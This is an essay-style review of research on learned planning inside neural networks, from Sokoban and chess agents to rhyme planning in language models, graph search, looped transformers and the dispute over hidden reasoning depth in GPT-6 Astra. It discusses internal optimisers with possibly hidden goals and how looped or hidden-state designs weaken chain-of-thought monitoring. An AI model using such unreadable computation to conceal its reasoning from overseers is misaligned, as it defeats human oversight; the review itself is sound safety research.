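Preliminary tests on other designs gave similar results. After 100 million training steps, a one-layer agent that repeats its layer nine times solved 84.9% of new levels, and a nine-layer agent that runs once per move solved 94.2%. Both contained plans that could steer them, though in the nine-layer agent the probes could read the plans clearly only in layers 6 to 9. A feed-forward ResNet also contained such plans. Probes for its box routes became more accurate up to about layer 10, and probes for the agent's own route up to about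 layer 16, which suggests that the network computed the box routes first. A network without recurrence can therefore still do the same kind of planning across its layers.

The results were less clear in Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The Sokoban labels didn't work there, but a version limited to the next 16 steps did. The plans seemed to lead to something nearby, such as a pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of them often changed. The board-shaped memory of the Sokoban networks makes this kind of plan easy to store. The researchers leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

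### How the plan grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the planning procedure to individual weights in another DRC(3,3) agent. They could read its plans without probes. The agent's three layers have 96 channels in total, each storing one number at every square. In 59 of them, a high value at a square means that the agent or a box will later move from there in a particular direction, or in one of a few directions. Erasing what these "path channels" carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels picked at random.

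The network updates its channels with convolution kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the values around it. The kernels build a plan in four stages:

1. Kernels that read the board switch on path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. "Plan extension kernels" lengthen these paths one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Some continue in a straight line and others make a turn. The straight ones are stronger, so a path tends to turn only when something is in the way.
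3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along a blocked path, which weakens it and lets another path take over.
4. Where two paths leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one is left.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third and fourth stages by interfering with them. In a 20 × 20 level, a path growing backwards from a target ran into a wall, retreated and found another way. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the path did not retreat, and the finished plan went through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped a path from weakening in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent ones. In another level with two equally good routes, the network normally dropped one, but it kept both when the researchers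 removed the connections between the two directions.

The mechanism also explains why the agent failed on zigzag corridors larger than 15 × 15. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels fade as a path gets longer, because training on small boards never required long paths. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let the same network solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25. Because their account led to a successful repair, it deserves more confidence than one that only fits past observations.

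Hubinger and colleagues had no clear example of an internal optimiser in 2019. Taufeeque and colleagues say they have found one that acts in an environment. They also say its internal measure of value differs from its reward, since the reward penalises every step but the strength of a path doesn't depend on its length. To show this, they gave the network two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer route, but chose the shorter one when the longer was three squares short instead of two.

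The network clearly compares options while it runs, so it meets the first half of Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Whether it has an explicit objective is less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues did not find a component that adds up a score for each complete plan. The network usually picks short routes because paths grow at a fixed rate and short ones tend to connect first. Breadth-first search, a standard textbook method, finds shortest routes for the same reason, without measuring their length. The missing step cost may therefore be a feature of how the network searches, and I would not read it as evidence of a different goal. Some behaviour remains unexplained, including what determines when the network switches between boxes and why small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level can change its plan.

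### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine in which a neural network suggests moves and a hand-written tree search explores them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and no recurrence, and it treats each of the board's 64 squares like a word in a text. It reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess with a single forward pass per move.

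In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White wins by moving a knight to g6, where a pawn has to take it, and then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight. They tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version could not.

The researchers first replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered board. When they did this in layer 10 at the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example), the average effect was enough to cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. They also took the largest effect in each position among the 61 squares with no special role, and the average of these was only enough to cut the probability from 50% to 37%.

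They then found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Of about 1.5 million numbers in the network that control such links, they set only the one for this link to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A simple probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

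These puzzles are unusually favourable to look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network uses it in every position. They also followed only the best line of play, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network compares alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

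The network sometimes finds the right move and then doesn't play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, though the effects were somewhat smaller on the unsolved puzzles. In 97.0% of the 8,648 puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

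Most of the lost solutions (87.3%) involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its late layers shift towards safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in the opposite direction, so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the lost puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had solved before. This network fits the description of a mixture, in which look-ahead influences the move but learned heuristics can outweigh it. An auditor who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions.

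### Does a built-in search prevent a learned one?

According to the hard-coding proposal, a network is less likely to learn search if developers have already provided it. Leela has a very good hand-written search, but its network learned to look ahead anyway. How much this counts against the proposal depends on what the training rewarded.

Leela's developers let the full engine play games against itself and record how often the search visited each possible move. They then train the network to predict those visits. If $N(m)$ is the number of visits to move $m$ and $\pi_\theta(m)$ is the probability that the network gives it, training minimises

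$$-\sum_m \frac{N(m)}{\sum_{m'} N(m')} \log \pi_\theta(m).$$

The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches by an earlier model, but the objective is similar.

This formula scores the network by itself. Suppose the search examines hundreds of positions and finds that a knight sacrifice leads to checkmate. The network has to predict the sacrifice in one forward pass, and its score doesn't account for the search that will help it during play. Training therefore rewards the network for looking ahead, and the reward grows as the search gets stronger. The hard-coding argument assumes instead that training scores the moves of the whole engine, so the search can make up for what the network misses. Leela is good evidence against the simple idea that putting a planner into a system keeps planning out of its network, but it hardly tests the original proposal.

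Imitating the search may have taught the network to look ahead. The network was trained only on the visit counts, not the tree of moves, so it could not have copied the search step by step. But the counts reflect what the search found, and looking ahead is one way to predict them. The Sokoban agents learned to plan without a search to imitate, so imitation isn't always necessary, although the game and the networks were very different. The network also imitated the search incompletely. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the lost puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Positions like these probably never came up in training, so the network fell back on a preference for safe moves, which usually works well.

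Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained another chess transformer, which plays about as well as Leela's without searching. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may also have learned to look ahead, but they didn't test it. Finding look-ahead there would not settle the question about imitation, because the network learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches.

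A proper comparison would train the same transformer in three ways:

- to predict the visits of a search, as Leela's network does;
- to win games by trial and error, with no search choosing the moves or labelling the positions;
- to suggest moves to a search with a generous fixed budget, where only the engine's results count.

Researchers could then repeat the square-by-square patching on the same puzzles. If look-ahead appeared in the first network but not in the second, imitation would be the likely cause. These two networks would have to be about equally strong, since better players may look further ahead however they learned. If look-ahead appeared in the second network but was much weaker in the third, the built-in search would have reduced it, as the hard-coding proposal predicts. The search budget matters because a search that can examine only a few moves would still gain a lot from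 a network that looks ahead. The published work on Leela examines existing networks and includes no such comparison.

### Movable targets and lasting goals

A network can also have an editable target even when there is no evidence that it plans. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. The researchers identified eleven channels that track where the cheese is, and they could partly control where the agent went by editing them. The agent had more than one goal, and which one it pursued depended on the maze.

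The edit changes where the agent goes in the current maze. It does not change whatever makes the agent head for cheese, which is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by an internal objective. Similarly, steering a Sokoban agent onto a longer route changes its plan for one level, but the agent still pushes the boxes onto the targets.

Some evidence suggests that the Sokoban planner is a stable mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the connections through which rival paths suppress each other had formed by 19 million of 2 billion training steps and kept the same pattern from then on, unlike the in-context learners that faded. Four more agents, trained from different starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. The agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning* still formed sensible plans on boards with extra boxes, boards where walls appeared partway through,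 and boards from which the researchers had removed the agent itself.

These results all come from one game and a single reward. None of the studies retrained a planner for a different reward to see whether its old goal persisted, and a network that accepts only Sokoban boards can't be tested for that goal in other settings. The dissection suggests that retraining might redirect the search by changing only the kernels that start paths at the targets, since these are largely separate from the kernels that extend the paths. The planning mechanism would then be stable, but its goal would be easy to replace. Researchers could check this by retraining an agent to push boxes onto some other kind of square and comparing its kernels before and after.

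## Planning found inside language models

The game networks learned from rewards for solving puzzles or from the results of a search, so looking ahead directly improved their training scores. Pre-training scores a language model only on how well it predicts the next token, and a model could do fairly well at this by choosing each word without preparing for later ones. The pre-caching experiments showed that training can still favour some preparation. Researchers have looked for such preparation mostly in rhyming verse, where a line has to end with a suitable word.

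### A rhyme chosen before its line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise until the last word and then pick one that rhymed and made sense.

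The researchers studied the model's internal workings by training a second network to imitate its non-attention layers. This network has 30 million "features", most of them inactive at any moment. Many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. The researchers traced which features influenced which, then tested this account by changing those features in the original model.

At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the rhyme sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". Inserting a feature for "green" from another poem at the line break made "green" the likely ending, but inserting it at other positions had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the inserted word 70% of the time.

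The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led the model to write "like a". Inserting "green" as the planned word changed the second line of a couplet about rain to "And all the world is wet and green."

The model's behaviour most resembles search at the line break, where it has two possible endings available before it writes the line. However, the study does not show that the model works out how each line would go and compares the results. The model may simply use the stronger candidate, much as the Sokoban agent takes the stronger of two rival paths.

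It is also unclear how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, their tool may have missed the features or the model may have improvised. They say the tracing method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their interventions are better evidence than the traces because the interventions act on the model itself.

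### Two conditions for planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two causal conditions for planning. Predicting a model's future output with a probe isn't enough, because a probe could do this for a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and counting needs no plan. The first condition, forward planning, is that a representation of a word causes the model to write that word later than the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to write words that lead up to that word. If a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", an early representation of Austin may meet the first condition, but it probably doesn't meet the second, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

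Their simplest test requires planning only one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to write "an" before "accountant", although "a" is much more common. They ran the test on five models from Qwen-3, an open-weight family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five got most of the cases requiring "a" right. In the cases requiring "an", the two smallest wrote "a" every time, the middle two did somewhat better, and only the largest got more than 80% right. In a similar task where four of five dogs leave, models below 14 billion parameters could work out how many remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

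In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated other features that favour "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this link in two ways:

- Where a model had correctly written "an", they set its planning features to zero, and "an" became less likely.
- Where a model had wrongly written "a", they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely. Multiplying random features did not help.

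Boosting the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that these models have a partly formed version of the mechanism. They had far fewer active planning features when they failed than when they succeeded. Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that needed "a". The models apparently write "a" by default and need the plan mainly to override that default, so this is another case in which a model uses both a heuristic and a plan.

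The "accountant" features appear to push the model towards "an" mainly through intermediate steps, because the interventions had much less effect when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features to block indirect effects. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, although this is less plausible for "is 1 dog". The evidence for planning is therefore good, although the plan extends only one word past the next.

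The same models planned much less in couplets. The largest produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, but it showed little sign of planning for most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so they met the first condition. To test the second, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under the intervention, then had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme when writing under the intervention, the resulting line should have been easier to finish than the original, but it was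 not. Some features did prepare short phrases such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

### Readable plans that a model does not use

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) drew a much broader conclusion, that implicit planning is universal. They tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they calculated the average difference between the activations for lines ending in one sound and lines ending in the other. Adding this difference to the activations at the end of the first line usually changed the rhyme of the second.

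The researchers also tested whether the second line led up to its rhyme by removing the first line and the second line's final word, then having each model fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word had the planned rhyme more often than chance. When they steered models towards a different answer to a question, the choice between "a" and "an" also changed.

Researchers disagree about couplets partly because they apply different standards. A line can pass Maar and colleagues' test if the few words before its final word suggest that word, as "bathed in golden" suggests "light". Hanna and Ameisen's stricter test requires a line written for a new rhyme to suit that rhyme better than the old line does.

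Where researchers intervene also matters. Changing the rhyme word's activations in an early layer is much like changing the word in the prompt, so the model will rhyme with the new word whether it plans or not. The line break is a better place to test for a stored plan because it has no sound of its own, and any rhyme stored there must have come from elsewhere. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect from steering at the line break only in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion.

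Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined this position in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the line break. The probes worked clearly better there than at the next token in every size of Gemma 3 and in the largest Qwen-3 and Llama models. Then they copied activations from a prompt with a different rhyme and counted how often the second line switched to it. These are the results when they patched all layers at one position:

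| Model | Layers | Switched after patching the rhyme word | Switched after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, 32 billion | 64 | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 48 | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 62 | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 80 | 75% | 2% |

An auditor using only the probes would have reported a plan at the line break in all four models, but only one model uses what is stored there. The others continue to draw on the rhyme word itself. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, information about the rhyme moves to the line break around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. Patching the route through those heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. The study used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 67% and 2%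 is too large for the small sample to matter much.

A model may still plan even if a patch at the line break fails. It could prepare a phrase later in the line, or use the rhyme word directly to choose earlier words. The failed patch rules out only one place where the model could store a plan, and a developer would want to know more than that.

### The same design at different sizes

The Qwen-3 models share a basic design and a training objective, yet only the largest of the five reliably prepared for "an". Choosing an ordinary transformer and next-token training therefore doesn't determine how much the model will plan. These experiments don't separate the effect of size from that of depth, since larger models in a family usually have more layers. But depth alone can't explain where the models store a rhyme. The Llama model has 18 more layers than the largest Gemma but doesn't move its rhyme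 to the line break. Ma and Rui don't establish what makes Gemma different.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, so training produces it only after the easier improvements have been made. Pre-training also protects a model from the consequences of poor planning, because it always supplies the correct earlier words. A model that predicts "a" where the text has "an" still sees "an" before it has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the model would have to continue from "a", which could create more pressure to plan.

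Training a model more on text it wrote itself might increase planning. If so, a developer could increase planning without changing the architecture. Maar and colleagues did not test this idea, but they found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on planning measures than models with pre-training alone, which fits it. However, the tuned models were also better at rhyming, and instruction tuning can involve several kinds of training, so the higher scores may have another cause.

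These experiments test planning only over short distances. The article task requires planning one word ahead, and the rhyming word in Ma and Rui's couplets came on average about eight tokens after the line break. A longer plan might also involve more decisions, and rhymes are poorly suited to testing that.

### Learning to search a graph

Graph problems let researchers choose how many steps a solution needs. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a list of one-way links between points, along with a start point and a goal. Each model had to name the next point on a route to the goal.

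The result depended heavily on the training data. Randomly generated graphs rarely required the model to look more than a step or two ahead, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to look further. The researchers then built a training set with equal numbers of problems at each look-ahead distance and no useful shortcuts. A six-layer model trained on this set solved almost every problem, including those from the other sets.

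Researchers who dissected a transformer that had learned to find routes between points found that it stored, for each point, a set of other points reachable from there. Each layer merged these sets, so the range of the search could grow exponentially with the number of layers, which suits a transformer's limited depth. The method is close to route planning that joins two halves of a route at a midpoint, and it works on all points in parallel.

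The model had more difficulty learning to search as the graphs grew. Adding parameters did not solve the problem, and neither did letting the model write intermediate steps. A model trained to look up to 12 steps ahead could look 13 or 14 steps ahead, but no further.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain part of this difficulty for a simpler question, whether two points are connected at all. Let $A$ be a table with a 1 wherever two points are linked or identical. In their simplified transformer, an attention layer can compare the rows of the table and use the results to combine them, which amounts to multiplying three copies:

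$$A \;\to\; A\,A^\top A = A^3.$$

The links run both ways, so $A^\top = A$. An entry of $A^3$ is positive when two points are at most three steps apart. The next layer can cube the result to get $A^9$, so $L$ layers cover $3^L$ steps. Ye and colleagues prove that this simplified model cannot cover more steps if its weights are nonnegative.

A standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs was almost perfect on similar graphs but got nearly every graph wrong when tested on pairs of separate ten-point chains. Points in a chain are at most nine steps apart, so by the $3^L$ rule two layers should have been enough. Ye and colleagues trace such failures to a shortcut in which the network guesses that points with many links are connected to each other. They show that training examples beyond a network's range strengthen this shortcut, while examples within range strengthen the correct algorithm.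 When they removed the examples beyond range, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the algorithm. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) also reports that performance depends on the type of graph, with near-perfect accuracy on grids and poor generalisation on separate chains.

Whether limiting a network's depth discourages search also depends on the training data. A shallow network may learn heuristics because its training problems are too hard for it, then learn a general procedure when developers give it easier ones.

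### A ceiling on what training discovers

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested whether a model could find a multi-step method without easier examples to build on. They used graphs with several arms of equal length running out from a centre. The model was given the links in random order and the end point of one arm, and had to name the first point on that arm. In each training run, they used arms of only one length and scored only the final answer.

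An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned to solve arms of up to three links. Extra layers, wider layers and more attention heads did not raise that limit. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 reached five links. When GPT-5.4 had to answer without writing any reasoning, it reached five with no examples in the prompt and seven with some. The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, but doing so might raise its limit.

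When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on arms of six, seven or eight links, the models did no better than guessing. Yet models trained on shorter arms could sometimes solve arms of up to eight links. The networks could therefore carry out a longer computation than they could learn directly from final answers alone. Models taught to write out the steps solved arms of twenty links after only 20 training updates.

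Those results give some support to monitoring a model's chain of thought, since long plans may have to appear there. But the limit applies to a form of training that gives models little help in learning long plans. Xu and colleagues note that in earlier work, small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems managed at least 15 steps. Ordinary text also mixes easy and hard problems, but large language models had already trained on such text, and none of those tested went beyond seven steps without task-specific training.

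The method the small transformer learned also involves little choice. Its attention seems to follow the links back from the end of the arm to the centre, and there is only one way back. So the experiment measures how many consecutive steps a model can learn to do internally. A search may need such steps, but a model can also do them without searching. The networks that Saparov and colleagues analysed come closer to search, because they keep track of where each option leads.

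### From a planned word to a goal

A model that plans to end a line with "rabbit" has a target for that line, which doesn't imply that it will favour the word in its next poem. The model needs a rhyme because the prompt asks for a couplet, and researchers can replace the target with "green" before the line begins. Hanna and Ameisen found that their planning features seemed to represent a word wherever it occurred, rather than marking it as a target. The closest thing to an internal objective is the criterion that makes one ending better than another, which here depends on the prompt.

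The grid study by Arghal and colleagues tests for goal representations more directly. They decoded upcoming moves from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B and also reconstructed a map of the grid. A probe with one hidden layer correctly identified the contents of a square about 70% of the time. It placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even in the largest grids. After the model had written its reasoning, the map was harder to decode and the next move was easier.

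Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's wrong moves against the map decoded from it, and found that on average 58% would have been right if that map were accurate. They take this as evidence that many errors come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of direction towards the goal. The evidence is fairly weak, because for every grid size the real grid accounted for more of the model's moves than the decoded map did. Two of the four possible moves are also often equally good in an open grid, so some wrong moves will look right on an inaccurate map by chance.

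Even a perfect map would show only that the model represents where the goal square is. The prompt tells the model to go there, and a different prompt could name another square. The model's tendency to pick up keys is a better candidate for a preference from training. When a grid had two equally short routes and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time, though nothing in the task rewarded this. But Arghal and colleagues suspect a learned association, which would have the same effect without any comparison of outcomes.

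Hanna and Ameisen suggest a way to look for hidden goals that can't be identified from a single word. Researchers would find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a general action, such as refusing a request or making a suggestion, and trace its causes. They say that few researchers have tried this. To establish that a model has a lasting goal, researchers would also have to show that the same internal cause drives the model's choices under unrelated prompts, and still does so after further training.

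## Evidence from deployed models and deeper hidden computation

Outsiders cannot look for such a cause in the most capable commercial models because the developers do not release the weights. The only evidence available to outsiders is how the models behave and what research papers, press reports and occasional company statements reveal about their design. On that evidence, developers have given up most of the features that were supposed to discourage internal optimisers.

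Developers abandoned narrow tasks first, since a general-purpose language model learns from text on almost every subject. Short horizons don't suit agent training either. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, describes how developers train a model to use a computer. The model receives a screenshot, chooses a click or a key press, receives a new screenshot, and repeats this until the task succeeds or fails. Training uses the final result as feedback, so an early click can receive credit for a success many steps later. MONA removes this kind of long-range credit.

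The limit on depth has lasted longer. Most transformers still run each layer once per token, and only the written token is fed back into the bottom layer. Researchers have relaxed this limit by repeating layers before producing each token and by passing hidden activations to the next token.

### Repeating a block of layers

A looped transformer computes for longer without storing more weights. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a well-known example called Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. Two opening layers $P$ turn the text $x$ into a set of activations $e$. A core block $R$ of four layers then updates a hidden state $s$ over and over, and two closing layers $C$ turn the last state into probabilities $p$ for the next token:

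$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

The state starts as random numbers, and $r$ is the number of loops. With 32 loops, the computation passes through $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers.

The block receives $e$ on every loop, as in the maze networks of Bansal and colleagues. Geiping and colleagues justify this by comparing the loop to gradient descent, which has to use its data at every step. They chose the design partly because they hoped that a model with a lot of computation and few parameters would learn general strategies instead of memorising. In the selection arguments, that same effect is the reason to worry about such a design.

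During training, the researchers drew the number of loops at random, with an average of 32. Most draws were below the average and a few were far above it. Whoever runs the finished model can choose the number, and the same weights work with 8, 32 or 64 loops. On a set of easy science questions, the researchers reported scores of 49.1%, 65.1%, 69.5% and 69.9% at four increasing loop settings, so most of the benefit came early. According to Raschka, performance on a test of choosing sensible sentence endings levelled off after about eight loops, while performance on mathematics problems and programming gained from more.

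Extra loops thus help most on problems that seem to need more steps, but these scores don't show that the model compares options. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a looped transformer can solve problems thought to be beyond any fixed depth, such as determining whether two points in a graph are connected, when the number of loops grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

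Looping adds computation but hardly any storage. Raschka describes experiments in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed the amount of memorised information. In terms of the toy model of task diversity, looping should make search at run time easier without making room for more stored answers.

Recent looped models use far fewer loops than Huginn. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model released in July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, which gives 44 layers of computation, fewer than the 62 in the largest Gemma 3. Its developers found that a third pass added too little to justify the extra computation. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* lists a 20-billion-parameter model called Loopie as the largest so far, with two loops. The list is a rough guide, because the essay's author had an AI model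 compile it and had not read most of the papers.

### Carrying hidden state from token to token

A standard transformer throws away its final activations once it has chosen a token. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the choice carries at most about 17 bits back to the bottom layer. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, send the discarded activations back as well. The input at step $t$ becomes

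$$u_t = \left(W^H h_{t-1}\right) \odot \sigma\!\left(W^G e_t\right),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ stands for the previous final activations, $e_t$ for the embedding of the new token, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ for learned weights. The function $\sigma$ turns each number in the second bracket into one between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each hidden value gets through.

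With this method, billion-parameter models matched or came close to standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text, while using less than 1% more computation per token. The base model also wrote shorter reasoning on a set of mathematics problems without losing accuracy. Raschka points out that the shortening disappeared after instruction tuning, and that the researchers did not check whether extra ordinary layers would have the same effect.

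Wang and colleagues are correct that the feedback adds no total depth in the asymptotic sense, because a model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens performs a chain of about $TL$ layers with or without it. But the feedback creates a second chain that never passes through a readable token, so opaque serial depth grows with every token written, as it does in continuous hidden reasoning.

The trained model seems to make little use of long unreadable chains. To avoid training one token at a time, the researchers ran each text through the network in several passes. Each pass gave every position the final activations that the previous pass had computed for the position before it. After $k$ passes, a hidden result can have travelled at most $k - 1$ tokens. The activations and the loss hardly changed after the third pass. If hidden chains a hundred tokens long had mattered for prediction, later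 passes should have kept changing the result. These experiments cover only next-token prediction on text, and reinforcement learning on hard problems might reward longer chains.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, days before OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, The Information reported that the model uses a looped design. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) collected reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly at OpenAI, warned that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI did not.

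Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph for its frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". The technology site TNW (2026) noted that people on both sides had co-written a position paper in July 2025 on the value of readable reasoning. They disagree about how much hidden depth is too much.

The looped design has been reported in the press but still not officially confirmed. Kahn treats it as established and says that OpenAI researchers described limits on its use. Raschka thinks it is highly likely, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers.

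If depth is all that matters, a 32-layer model looped twice is no more worrying than a 64-layer model without loops. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, raised a different concern, that OpenAI may have set the number of loops low for now and may be able to raise it with little or no retraining. An ordinary transformer's depth can't be increased this way. Huginn shows that a looped model's can, although the essay also cites models that became unreliable when run for more loops than were used in training. Pachocki's figure describes the depth of the present models, so it doesn't establish whether Astra's loops could be increased this way, or by how much.

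A factor of two may also matter more than it sounds. The same essay cites an estimate, from tests of open-weight models, that a 1.3-fold increase in layers doubles the length of task a model can do without written reasoning. Length here means how long a person would need. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the length by

$$2^{\ln 2 / \ln 1.3} \approx 6.2.$$

The essay's author, who worked on the estimate, has little confidence in the exact number because the models differed in other ways. The author also expects repeated layers to add less than new ones.

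Kahn reports that Pachocki told readers OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture. On 6 September Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026). A point-by-point summary, *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*, includes his view that monitoring a model's chain of thought is becoming less effective. He had already attributed that trend to causes other than architecture. Late in September, *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay explaining the dispute, still had to use made-up layer counts in its illustration, 120 for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow, which would replace such guesses.

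### What Astra can do without written steps

Several people measured how well Astra answers when it cannot write anything down first. One independent test uses random sequences of arithmetic steps that update four variables, with each new value depending on earlier ones. The model must immediately give the final value of one variable. At a 50% success rate, Astra managed sequences about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as GPT-4.

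The test's author cautioned that this proved nothing by itself, and later found that Astra could use statistical tricks to predict some long, simple sequences without doing every step. Multiplication and division make some results more likely than others, which helps a model guess. The author therefore wrote one version with only swaps and another with only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. The swap version works like a shell game, so a sequence three times as long may need only slightly more depth.

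Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, used questions that chain several facts together. One asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave his name to a certain city's airport. Identifying the city less directly adds steps:

| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
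|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 of Subramani's prompts. He calls the study unsystematic, and it has no error bars. Because he made up many of the questions himself, he no longer strongly suspects that Astra had seen the answers in training.

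His tentative explanation is that loops give a model several chances to look up facts. Suppose a transformer stores the names of airports in layer 10 but doesn't identify which city the question refers to until layer 20. By then it can't look up the airport unless a later layer also stores the name. Looping would run layer 10 again after the city has been identified. This could help a model even if its total depth had not increased much.

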